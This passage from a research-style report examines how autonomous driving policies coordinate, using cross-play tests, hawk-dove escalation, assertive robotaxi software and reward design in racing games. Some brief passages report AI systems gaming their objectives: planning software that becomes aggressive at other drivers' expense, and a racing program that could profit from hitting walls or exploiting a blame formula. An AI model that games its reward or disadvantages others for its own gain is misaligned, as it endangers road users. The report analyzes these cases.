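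More training does not necessarily fix the opposite fault, waiting too long. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a policy trained with 100 billion steps of self-play in 1,000 highly interactive scenes, each with eight kinds of traffic. The policy ran out of time in 23.1% of the tests and caused a collision in 3.8%. In most of the timeouts, it kept yielding or stayed in a deadlock. Another billion steps of self-play fixed 4.9% of the timeouts.

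The team then used the same budget differently. When the policy failed in training, the program went back to an earlier moment and had it try again with other reward weights, ranging from cautious to aggressive. It kept a successful retry only if no other vehicle was left worse off, then trained the policy to drive that way under its normal weights. This fixed 45.9% of the timeouts in the test scenes. The retries used the same network, so the policy could already resolve many deadlocks but did not do so under its normal weights.

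### Adding a little human driving data

The Tartu team would like to reward proper yielding directly, but it has found no general way to compute whether a car yielded at a stop line. It suggests learning such behavior from people. *SPACeR* (2025) had already combined self-play with a large model trained on human driving, which gave the simulated cars a signal of how humanlike their driving was.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found that much less data can be enough. They took 200 nine-second clips of people driving, 30 minutes in all, and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained a separate policy by self-play, with 1 point for reaching its goal and a loss of 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The training minimized

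L + 0.075D,

where L is the ordinary self-play loss, which falls as the policy earns more reward. D measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the imitator's, in the situations the policy gets itself into. The policy can still depart from human habits, but only where the extra reward is worth the penalty. On its own, the imitator drove badly, completing only 37% of test scenes without a collision or leaving the road. It was still good enough to steer the other policy toward human habits.

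The main test put one car running the policy among replays of recorded human traffic. The car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes when trained by pure self-play and in 0.7% when trained with the human data. The collisions were also milder with the human data, as the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Pure self-play had taught the car to rush, and it finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds with the human data. Training with the human data also kept the car's position along the route much closer to the human driver's.

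It is less clear that the car yields as people do. Cornelisse and colleagues report that it yields at intersections, keeps longer gaps and avoids cutting in, compared with pure self-play, but they base this on watching videos and don't give a yielding rate. The replayed drivers never react to the car, so a policy that hangs back will do well among them whether or not it follows a human rule. Policies the team trained directly against the replays did better still among the replayed drivers, causing collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes, but they caused collisions in 0.8 to 1.2% when driving among copies of themselves. A low collision rate against replays is therefore weak evidence that a policy can settle who goes first with a driver who responds.

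The improvement seems to extend to traffic that reacts, but it is smaller. In 200 scenes chosen because the car's path crossed many others, human data reduced the rate of collisions the car caused among replayed drivers from 4.9% to 2.6%. When the other cars instead followed simple rules for keeping their distance, the rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%.

The policy also could not have learned the legal rule itself, because its cars observe lanes, lane markings and road edges but not stop signs or traffic lights. They can copy human yielding only as far as they can infer it from the road layout and other vehicles' movements. Half an hour of ordinary driving probably contains few contested maneuvers to learn from.

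Human data doesn't seem to fix excessive waiting either, at least when it is added late. When Wei and colleagues added a similar penalty to their policy after self-play training, its average score in the interactive scenes barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.7 out of 100, though it rose from 66.8 to 69.9 in randomly chosen scenes. Using the human data from the start might work better.

The 63 Tartu conflicts would be a good test of whether human data changes who yields. The researchers would need to train a policy on human driving and let it observe stop lines. If the side-road car then yielded in far more than 41% of the conflicts, and hiding the lines undid the improvement, the policy would have learned to use the legal rule.

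## Policies from separate training runs on the same road

In the 63 Tartu conflicts, both cars ran the same policy, so they shared whatever unwritten rule decided which one yielded. A second training run could have produced a different rule, and the tests would not have revealed it. Researchers look for such mismatches with cross-play. They train a policy several times, put policies from separate runs in the same scene, and compare the results with how each policy does with copies of itself.

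Separate training runs can differ even when the code, map and rewards are identical, because each makes its own random draws, which the computer generates from a starting number called a seed.

### A two-convention example

Suppose two training runs produce policies P and Q for an unmarked crossing where one car comes from the other's right. P lets the car from the right go first, and Q lets the car from the left go first. The table shows how often both cars get through.

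| | Car from the left runs P | Car from the left runs Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Car from the right runs P** | 100% | 0% (both go and collide) |
| **Car from the right runs Q** | 0% (both wait) | 100% |

Both policies are perfect on the diagonal, where the pairs come from the same run, so a developer who tested P only against P would see no sign of trouble. The usual measure is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the others (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*). Here the difference is 100 percentage points. A difference near zero means the policies do as well with partners from other runs as with their own copies.

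The test can miss a convention if it includes too few runs. If each run were equally likely to settle on P or Q, five runs would all settle on the same one about 6% of the time. But if the shape of the roads led 90% of runs to P, five runs would all agree 59% of the time, and the test would then show no gap. Two runs picked at random would still clash 18% of the time.

Self-play avoids this weakness in chess and Go. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains that when one player's gain is the other's loss, all optimal strategies are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one a training run finds. This isn't true when the players need to cooperate. The paper's example is robots that avoid each other by swerving left or right. Two robots that meet head-on pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left, but if one swerves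 to its right and the other to its left, they are still in each other's way.

### Zero-shot coordination

Zero-shot coordination is when a policy coordinates with a partner it did not train with, without prior agreement on what to do. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced it as a research problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In the version in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), the parties may agree on a learning method, but each implements it alone, and they can't agree on a seed. Their policies first interact in cross-play.

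Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) recounts that policies that scored well together in Hanabi failed with partners from separate training runs.

Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called other-play, which uses symmetries the designer already knows about. During training, the partner plays a relabeled version of the same game, so conventions that depend on the labels stop working. At the crossing, the relabeling could randomly swap left and right for one car. A policy of letting the car from the right go first would then fail half the time, but one based on which car is nearer would be unaffected, because mirroring a scene doesn't change distances.

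Hu and colleagues found that other-play policies scored higher in Hanabi than ordinary self-play policies when paired with independently trained partners, and also did better with human partners in preliminary tests. Other-play is harder to apply to a street because the designer has to list the symmetries, and lane markings, parked cars and traffic law leave few exact ones. A rule such as "the nearer car goes first" also doesn't settle which car goes first when two are equally near.

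### Cross-play in driving simulators

An early cross-play test with driving policies found no clear problem. Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) built *Nocturne*, a simulator that uses recorded street scenes and lets each car observe only what a driver could see from its position. They trained a policy in five separate runs. For each pair of runs, they had one policy drive half the cars and the other drive the rest in each of 100 scenes.

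But these policies drove poorly. In the main tests, 71.7% of cars reached their goals and 20.3% collided with a vehicle or the road edge. Only about a quarter of the vehicles had a recorded path that crossed another vehicle's, and cars with more such crossings failed much more often. If mixing the policies had caused an additional 10% of the cars with crossing paths to fail, the overall success rate would have fallen by only about 2.5 points, which would be easy to miss. Vinitsky and colleagues warned that a problem might still emerge once the policies became good enough to learn arbitrary ways of breaking symmetry.

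Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested much better policies. Their method, NOMAD, adapts a driving policy to a new city without recordings of local drivers. It starts with a policy that imitates drivers in one city, such as Boston, then trains it by self-play on a map of the new city, such as Singapore, with a penalty for straying too far from the original policy. In Singapore, this raised the share of cars that reached their destinations from 42% to over 90%.

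The team then tested all 25 pairings of policies from five training runs. The table gives the results for the most successful saved version of the policy in each new city.

| City of the recordings | New city | Success with copies | Success with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Singapore | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Singapore | Boston | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Singapore | Pittsburgh | 86.2% | 85.8% |

The two averages differed by at most half a percentage point across all 48 saved versions tested. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the imitation policy, which kept every run close to the same humanlike driving style. They also trained policies from scratch in Singapore, with no human data, and these succeeded about 99% of the time when driving among copies of themselves. Cross-play between those runs would be a good check on the explanation. If they clashed and the NOMAD runs did not, the human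 data would explain the difference.

The success rate is not very sensitive to who yields, though. In Singapore, NOMAD reduced off-road failures from 36.0% to 0.9% and failures involving a collision from 3.9% to 0.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from staying on unfamiliar roads, which a car can usually do whatever policy the other cars are running. Policies could clash slightly over priority without changing the average success rate much.

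Wang and colleagues also tested NOMAD among replays of recorded human traffic. It succeeded less often than among copies of itself, but still far more often than the original imitation policy in every city pair. They suggest that NOMAD had learned merges and yields that depend on the other driver responding, which a recording cannot do.

If that is right, all five runs may have learned to rely on a responsive partner, and the cross-play test would not have shown it because every partner in the test was responsive. Cross-play between seeds can reveal only habits that differ from run to run. For example, the Tartu policy relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation, but a second Tartu run with the same habit would probably have been a good partner for it.

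Testing with replayed traffic reveals some of these shared habits but has its own problems. The pure self-play policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained collided in 1.0% of cases among copies of itself and 2.7% among replayed drivers. Adding 30 minutes of human data lowered the rates to 0.2% and 2.0%, so the difference between the two settings hardly changed. With replayed drivers, the policy caused far fewer collisions, but the collisions it did not cause rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, probably because the car now waited more often and recorded drivers who could not brake for it hit it from behind.

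### Drone racing and league training

Changing a policy's partners made a large difference in drone racing. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained policies to race four drones around a 75-meter course with seven gates. One method trained four separate networks together in the same races. These drones almost never hit one another because they had learned different but compatible lines through the course.

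The team then raced each of these policies against copies of itself. On average, a drone got through only about 60% of the race before crashing. This is the reverse of the example with P and Q, since the policies did well with their training partners and badly with copies. A policy that has learned to take the inside line needs partners that take the other lines, but its copies all head for the inside. In both cases, good results with training partners hid how much the policy depended on them.

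Geles and colleagues reduced this dependence with league training, in which a policy meets varied opponents. Three-quarters of the time, the opponents were earlier versions of the policy itself, with recent versions more likely to appear. Otherwise they came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these had learned to fly the course as fast as possible without observing other drones, and the other 16 were taken at various stages of training from groups that had learned together.

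This variety helps because the policy's reward is an average over many kinds of opponent. Always taking the inside line brings a high reward when the others leave it free, but a low one when a drone that can't detect anyone is already there. The policy gets more reward by adjusting to where the other drones are going. League policies completed about 90% of the race when four copies flew together, but only 56% with eight copies, twice as many as in training.

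Training only against earlier versions also gave about 90% with four copies, so the fixed pool made little difference in that case. The pool mattered more in crowded races and against unfamiliar policies. Geles and colleagues simulated 64,000 races, drawing the four competitors from policies trained in five different ways. The league policies had the highest completion rate. Policies trained only against their own earlier versions completed about 80% of their races, and those trained alone crashed in most of theirs. The comparison somewhat favors the league, because two of the rival methods also supplied policies for its training pool.

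The caution made the league policies only slightly slower. They averaged 4.96 seconds a lap, compared with 4.93 for the policies that had learned to fly alone. But the policies trained alone also took the largest share of first places, despite crashing most often, and Geles and colleagues point out that they might be the better choice if only winning counts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a risky drone wins 40% of its races and crashes in the other 60%, while a careful one wins 20%, finishes behind another drone in 70% and crashes in 10%. If only wins count, at one point each, the risky drone averages 0.4 points a race and the careful one 0.2. If each crash also loses half a point, the risky drone averages 0.1 and the careful one 0.15. Which policy ranks higher depends on the scoring, so a developer who picks policies by how often they get through first may end up with the risky one.

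The league policies also flew real drones in races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion who was unlike any opponent in their training. In one-on-one races, the drones always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance. When three drones raced against him, they completed about 92% and he completed 58%. Schaepper and a drone collided only once, in a one-on-one race. These results are encouraging, but there were only nine races, and the drones were usually in front, so they seldom had to predict what he would do next.

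### Two rules for making way

Language models have failed more dramatically in a test that deliberately gave them conflicting rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which co-author Sumeet Motwani contributed. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on American rules for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. In the training examples, the American rule was to move right and the Indian rule was to move left.

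The two models then controlled cars on a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind. GPT-4 Vision turned each scene into a written description, and the fine-tuned models replied with simple actions such as moving to the right lane. The researchers counted a failure whenever conflicting moves blocked the ambulance. The American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 scenes, while two copies of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning failed in two of 40.

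The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is far less capable than current models. More importantly, the researchers built the conflict into the experiment. The result is good evidence that incompatible conventions can block a road even when both drivers want to clear it, but it can't show how often such conventions would arise on their own. Hammond and colleagues say the experiment is simple and may not reflect driving with real sensors and continuous control.

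The baseline also leaves some doubt about what caused the 31 failures, because it paired two models that had learned neither rule. The experiment did not pair two American models or two Indian ones, the diagonal cells of the cross-play table. If those pairs had also failed often, some of the 31 failures would have come from the fine-tuning itself.

A policy for a real car would normally follow the rule of the country it is in, so this clash should be rare. Even when a policy was trained to drive on the other side of the road, other differences can matter more. Wang and colleagues mirrored their map of Singapore, where traffic keeps left, so that the Boston imitation policy could keep right. Its success rate in Singapore rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%, compared with 55.8% in Boston. Unfamiliar road layouts probably caused much of the remaining difference.

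### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests gave the policies different amounts of freedom. When an ambulance approaches on a two-lane road, moving left and moving right work equally well. Most of the recorded street scenes in the NOMAD tests leave fewer choices, because a car must keep to its lane and follow the road, and the first car to reach a junction can usually go. The human recordings narrow the options further, because a policy that stays close to them will tend to copy whichever solution people use.

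This suggests that average street scenes are unlikely to reveal private conventions. A better cross-play test would use only near-ties, such as two cars reaching an unmarked junction together or meeting halfway along a narrow street. It would also count collisions and deadlocks separately, since pairing P with Q produces one or the other depending on which car runs which policy.

Greater skill can make a clash of conventions more or less harmful. Bad drivers fail for so many other reasons that such a clash is hard to detect, as in Nocturne. Better drivers may rely on a precise convention, and their performance may then drop further when a partner doesn't share it. For example, the paths of the drones that learned together fitted so well that the drones didn't need to learn what to do when another drone was in the way. But a skilled policy can also recover from a mismatch, such as by braking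 when the other car unexpectedly goes. Whether training encourages reliance on a convention or recovery from a mismatch depends largely on whether the policy meets partners that break the convention.

Training with varied partners can't remove the need for a convention altogether. Suppose a policy trains at the crossing with partners that follow P half the time and Q the other half. Neither fixed rule will succeed more than half the time, so the policy may learn to wait until it detects what the other car is doing, which works with both P and Q. But if two cars with this policy meet, each may wait for the other and they will deadlock.

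### Whether training runs can stand in for companies

Most of these tests change only the random seed, which is a weak substitute for testing policies from different companies. Policies trained from different seeds still have the same code, map, sensors, rewards and training data, while Waymo and Zoox share none of these by design. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) distinguishes zero-shot coordination, where partners are trained with the same method, from "ad-hoc teamplay", where they are trained with different methods. Robotaxis from rival companies fit the second description better.

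Policies from different developers would differ in more than their random seeds, and Wolski and colleagues tested some of those other differences. They wrote 22 versions of an other-play program for Yokai, a cooperative card game, changing the type of neural network and details such as how the learning rate falls during training. They trained each version with eight seeds, then dropped the 11 versions whose policies scored too low even with their own copies. Policies from the remaining versions averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference that chance could easily produce.

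So if developers agree on other-play, differences in how they code it may not matter much. But other-play is designed to prevent private conventions, and the robotaxi companies have not agreed on any common training method. Wolski and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing two training settings meaningfully affected cross-play under a more ordinary method. They also note that their own result covers one game and one algorithm, and might not hold for others.

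The drone races went further by mixing training methods and including one policy with a different network design, so they come closest of these tests to an encounter between vehicles from different companies. However, one team wrote all five methods and ran them in one simulator with identical drones. A comparable test with cars would be fairly easy to set up in Tartu, where Sisask and colleagues trained two quite different networks on the same map. One was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and the other was a simpler network with a short memory. Repeating the 63 conflicts with one network in each car would show whether the two networks had learned the same order of priority.

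If the two networks had learned unrelated rules and neither adjusted to the other, they would choose clashing actions in about half of the conflicts. A much lower rate would suggest that the layout of the scene had led both to learn the same rule, or that they could recover when their rules clashed. Swapping the networks between the cars would help distinguish these explanations, because under a shared rule the same car would go first before and after the swap.

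Testing policies that differ only in their training seed probably makes coordination between companies look easier than it is, but companies also have some advantages that these tests leave out. If they train on recordings of people in the same city, their policies may learn the same local habits, even if their software has nothing else in common. Their cars also meet on the street every day, so each company can record how a rival's cars behave and add similar ones to its own training. Policies in a cross-play test can't adapt to each other this way because they stop learning before they meet.

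## Assertive driving and whether it escalates

A company that records how rival cars behave can use the recordings to avoid conflicts with them or to get its own cars through first. If other cars nearly always give way, its cars save time by going first. Each developer then has a reason to make its cars more assertive, meaning more ready to claim contested space and rely on others to yield. If every developer does this, the cars that once gave way start to push forward too.

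### The hawk-dove model

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price developed a model of this kind in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. On the road, the hawks are bold drivers, who always claim the space, and the doves are yielding drivers, who give way to them. Drivers meet in random pairs, and going first is worth V. Two yielding drivers settle who goes first without clashing, and each goes first half the time. Two bold drivers clash, and each is equally likely to gain V or lose C, where C is larger than V. The table shows the average result for each kind of driver when V = 1 and C = 20.

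| | Other driver is bold | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Bold driver** | (V − C)/2 = −9.5 | V = 1 |
| **Yielding driver** | 0 | V/2 = 0.5 |

If everyone yields, each driver averages 0.5. The first bold driver gets 1, twice as much, so others have a reason to copy it. But as boldness spreads, bold drivers meet one another more often. If p is the share of bold drivers, the two styles do equally well when

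p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2,

which simplifies to p = V/C, or 5% with these numbers. If 10% of drivers were bold, they would average −0.05 and yielding drivers 0.45, so some bold drivers would do better by switching back.

The model therefore predicts that escalation stops once 5% of drivers are bold. At that share, one meeting in 400 is a clash and every driver, bold or not, averages 0.475, slightly less than when everyone yielded. If both drivers lost C in a clash, as they usually do in a crash, the stable share would be only 2.5%.

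Penalties lower the share further. If a bold driver pays an average fine of F per meeting, whether or not there is a clash, the stable share becomes (V − 2F)/C. With F = 0.25 it falls to 2.5%, and with F = 0.5 it reaches zero, because a bold driver gains at most 0.5 more than a yielding one before the fine.

Better collision avoidance has the opposite effect. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 clashes end in hard braking and delay that cost 10, and one ends in a crash that costs 10,000. The average cost is about 20, as in the table. If better brakes and sensors made crashes ten times rarer per clash, the average cost would fall to about 11 and the stable share of bold drivers would rise to 9%. Crashes would fall by about two-thirds instead of nine-tenths, because there would be more clashes.

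The model treats each driver as independent, but a robotaxi company sets the driving style of its whole fleet. If its cars are 2% of traffic and everyone else yields, making them all bold raises their average from 0.5 to 0.79. If they are 10% of traffic, the same decision lowers it to −0.05, because they clash with one another too often. A large company therefore has more reason for restraint than a small one, unless its cars recognize each other and take turns, which would raise the 10% fleet's average to 0.95.

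### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo deliberately made its cars more assertive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told The Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive." He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because the city gets busy, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. In explaining the change, he didn't mention rival robotaxis or drivers who take advantage of Waymos.

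Waymo's cars used to behave much like the yielding driver in the model. If a Waymo and another car reached a stop sign together, the Waymo would wait. By late 2025 the reporter had watched one at a multilane four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting for its own turn. A pedestrian said a Waymo accelerated as soon as he was past the front of it. A driver saw two of them change lanes together in a tunnel, and police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn.

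NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) attributed abrupt lane changes, illegal U-turns and other risky maneuvers to the new programming. Waymo did not go that far, and Ludwick would not discuss particular violations. A car that makes an illegal U-turn may have missed the sign. The four-way stop is better evidence of assertiveness, because the car gained priority by moving when it did.

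Waymo has described the limits on its cars' assertiveness in fairly general terms. Ludwick said the company designs the software to respect the rules of the road, but that the car has to make a trade-off when those rules conflict. After a San Francisco resident passed on a friend's report of a Waymo car rolling through a stop sign, the company said it designs its cars to come to a full stop at them. It has not published a measure of assertiveness, such as how small a gap a car will accept or how long it waits before going.

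The company also cited its safety record of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over about 100 million driverless miles. But that figure combines miles from before and after the change. To find out whether assertiveness affected safety, someone would need to compare software versions on the same streets.

Passengers may reward the change even if it has nothing to do with other robotaxis. One frequent rider told the Journal that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they were not agile enough, and that she once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now takes them there without hesitation, though some of their passes feel close.

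### Tesla's driving styles

Tesla lets its customers choose how assertive the car is. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is not strictly an autonomous vehicle, because a human must watch the road and take over when necessary. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) that FSD version 14 replaced the owner's control over maximum speed with five profiles, ranging from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". The profiles affect the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes.

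Tesla added a driving profile called Mad Max in October 2025. It has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile, according to release notes quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that Tesla had tested a mode with the same name in 2018 and withdrawn it after a public outcry.

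The profile names don't reliably indicate how the cars drive. IT之家 reports that a profile's behavior can change considerably between updates, and that some owners complain Standard is too fast while others find that Mad Max sometimes stays below the speed limit. In August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, in effect ruled out bringing back the maximum-speed setting. He has said that Tesla wants FSD to match each driver's preferences.

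NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max mode and said that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. NHTSA (2025) had already opened a formal investigation on October 7, nine days before a widely shared post announced the mode's arrival, although Jalopnik's headline suggests that the mode triggered an investigation. The investigation covers about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concern red lights and driving into opposing lanes.

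In December, NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla a detailed list of questions for that investigation. The agency asked about red lights, wrong-way driving, lane use and the warnings drivers receive, but did not mention Mad Max or speed profiles. It has asked about Mad Max separately, but the formal investigation concerns violations that could happen under any profile. That investigation was still open in March 2026, according to Electrek.

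In the hawk-dove model, the driver who gains from boldness also bears its risks. With FSD, the gains and risks are split among several parties. Tesla designs the profiles and can use them to attract buyers, the owner picks one and pays any speeding ticket, and other road users bear part of the crash risk. Tesla appears to have seen some promotional value in boldness. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that the company reposted a message praising the mode for weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace."

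### How people treat cautious cars

People can also take the bold driver's role in the model, while cautious autonomous vehicles yield. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyzes this for pedestrians at crosswalks. Someone who steps out in front of a human driver takes a risk, because the driver may be distracted or refuse to stop. A careful autonomous vehicle removes most of that risk. According to a summary from Millard-Ball's university, UC Santa Cruz, pedestrians in the model can "act with impunity," and the resulting delays could put people off autonomous vehicles in cities.

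Millard-Ball also saw a possible benefit in this, since it could encourage neighborhoods built around walking. One of the argument's assumptions, described in The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, is that people can tell which cars drive themselves. When few cars do, a pedestrian who isn't sure may wait. Waymo's roof-mounted sensors make its cars easy to recognize, but a privately owned Tesla looks the same whether or not FSD is on.

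*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an online experiment in which volunteers playing a simplified driving game exploited a car that yielded, which the paper calls right-of-way bullying. The researchers then gave the car a policy of punishing bullies. The car looks for a response that sets the bully back enough to remove any gain from bullying, while setting itself back as little as possible. Repeat bullying fell significantly.

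That remedy would be difficult to use on a street. The punished driver has to meet the car again, or at least expect the rest of the fleet to respond the same way. The car would also have to punish the driver without creating danger, and the paper leaves open how such a policy would work alongside built-in safety features.

The largest comparison from real traffic is *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026). The researchers searched 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo's cars and found 706 cases in which a human driver cut in just ahead of the Waymo, and 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human driver nearby.

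| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers left about 2 meters less space in front of a Waymo, but the shortest gaps were less common there. The median gap was still 1.74 meters shorter when the team compared only cases where the car behind was traveling at 40 to 65 kilometers per hour.

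Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or may have correctly judged that it brakes reliably, so a shorter gap is safe. They take the greater speed advantage as a sign of exploitation, because it suggests that drivers expect the Waymo to make room. But a driver going faster than the car behind is pulling away from it and needs less room. At the median speeds in the table, the 2-meter difference would disappear in a little over two seconds. The gap was closing in only 61 of the 706 cases.

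The study also reviews smaller studies with similar findings. In a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they interacted with an autonomous vehicle, which the researchers attributed to exploitation. Two other teams found that human drivers kept shorter distances behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones. But following closely doesn't give a driver priority, so trust in the car ahead explains that result at least as well as exploitation does.

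These studies make it likely that people drive differently around cautious cars, but they don't establish why. They also can't show whether Waymo's change made a difference, because the company first released the recordings behind the cut-in study in 2021. Repeating the comparison with recordings from 2026 would help, because if drivers had been exploiting the Waymos, the gaps should have grown as the cars became less willing to give way.

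### Boldness learned in training

A car can also become assertive without anyone choosing that setting. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that as planning software got better at optimizing a car's own safety, speed and ride quality, its behavior went from too cautious to too aggressive. The better software identified ways to benefit the car that weaker software had missed, including some that disadvantaged other drivers.

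Their remedy adds a courtesy term to the car's objective, which penalizes the car for making another driver worse off. In the hawk-dove table, a bold driver who meets a yielding one gains 0.5 compared with sharing priority, and the yielding driver loses 0.5. A car that weighed the other driver's loss equally with its own gain would have no reason to be bold. In the team's tests, courteous cars left more space when merging in front of a human driver.

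In racing games, an objective that rewards getting ahead can also reward collisions. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an early program for the game that lost points for touching a wall, in proportion to its speed. Without that penalty, it could have learned to save time by hitting walls, since a wall can turn a car faster than its brakes and tires can.

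Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony program that became widely known in 2022, beat champion players of the racing game. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists the parts of its reward. Sophy earned points for making progress and passing opponents, and lost points when they passed it. It also lost points for any contact with another car, and there was a more complicated penalty based on an estimate of who was at fault.

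Each contact penalty has a weakness that the other may help correct. If a car loses points for every contact, an opponent who is willing to crash can force it to give way. If it loses points only when it is at fault, it has less reason to avoid a crash that would be blamed on someone else. Under this penalty, the program can also learn to exploit mistakes in the formula that assigns blame.

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a newer program that drives in Gran Turismo 7 using camera images. It outperformed the human champion but spent more time in contact with other cars. Sophy, which gets exact positions from the game, had less contact than the newer program, so some of the extra contact may come from poorer perception rather than more assertive driving. The researchers had also selected a saved version of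 the program whose contact time was below that of the worst human they observed. With a stricter limit, they might have chosen a gentler version.

The way researchers choose a program can affect how boldly it acts, as in the drone races. The rewards can also affect this. The simulated Tartu cars drove recklessly when the penalty for collisions was small.

The results from games don't transfer directly to streets. In a race, one car can gain a place only if another loses one, while two cars on a narrow street both benefit from clearing it quickly. In a game, a crash also just lowers the score by an amount the designers choose.

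### Whether companies are escalating against each other

Waymo's statements and Tesla's driving profiles show that engineers have made real cars bolder. The evidence that training can produce boldness on its own comes from simulators and games. No company appears to have said that training made its street cars bolder without anyone intending it.

Escalation between companies remains a prediction. One developer would have to make its cars bolder because another had done so, and the other would then have to respond. Waymo said it was responding to busy streets, and Tesla says it is trying to match its drivers' preferences. The Austin standoffs aren't evidence of escalation either, since a single clip can't show whether a car has become bolder or why.

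Competition for passengers could look very similar. If riders prefer the faster service, two companies may both make their cars bolder, even in cities where those cars never meet. The advantage then doesn't depend on the rival giving way, and clashes between the two fleets wouldn't limit it.

Records of software versions could help separate these explanations. Suppose Waymos and Zooxes reach unmarked junctions together and each goes first half the time. After a Waymo update, the Waymos go first 60% of the time. If Zoox's next update brings the figure back to 50%, and the same happens several times, that would suggest a spiral. If both companies' cars became bolder at the same rate in cities where they don't meet, passengers or traffic would be a better explanation.

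### Liability, recalls and reputation

Waymo's experience in November 2026 shows how severe a regulator's response can be. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from California freeways starting November 11. Three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. In a separate incident, one had tried to get past a line of highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction-site incidents and that there were no collisions.

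The company then stopped driving on freeways in other states too. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that on November 20 it recalled its cars over problems at closed freeway lanes and at intersections where a person directs traffic. The recall was a software update, so it kept no cars off the road. Losing freeway access hurts a robotaxi company far more. The ban applied to the whole fleet after a few cars had made mistakes, whereas a human driver who tried to pass the same patrol cars would have risked only their own license.

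Neither the regulator nor Waymo has linked the Interstate 280 incident to the more assertive software. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a video in which the car edges toward an opening, hesitates, and falls back after officers close the gap. The car may have tried to take space that its software had identified as contested, or it may have failed to recognize that the patrol cars were closing the road. More caution toward other vehicles would help in the first case but might not in the second.

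Liability has a stronger effect on robotaxis than on cars with a human at the wheel. When FSD speeds, the owner gets the ticket, but a robotaxi has no driver to take the blame. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began reviewing whether to grant a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles, exceed speed limits in active school zones. The petition includes three videos and reports no crashes.

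Companies can get bad publicity for cars that drive too boldly or too cautiously. The patrol-car video had more than 3.3 million views within two weeks, but people also share videos of Waymos that wait too long and block a street. To avoid both kinds of video, a company has to make its cars bold enough to keep moving and cautious enough to obey the police.

Regulators have mostly acted on behavior that breaks a rule, such as entering a closed lane or running a red light. But a car that always sets off a fraction of a second before the others at a four-way stop, or closes a gap before someone can merge, may break no rule. In the model, the average fine F for such assertive driving is close to zero, and only the losses from clashes limit how far it spreads.

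## Fleets that choose routes as a group

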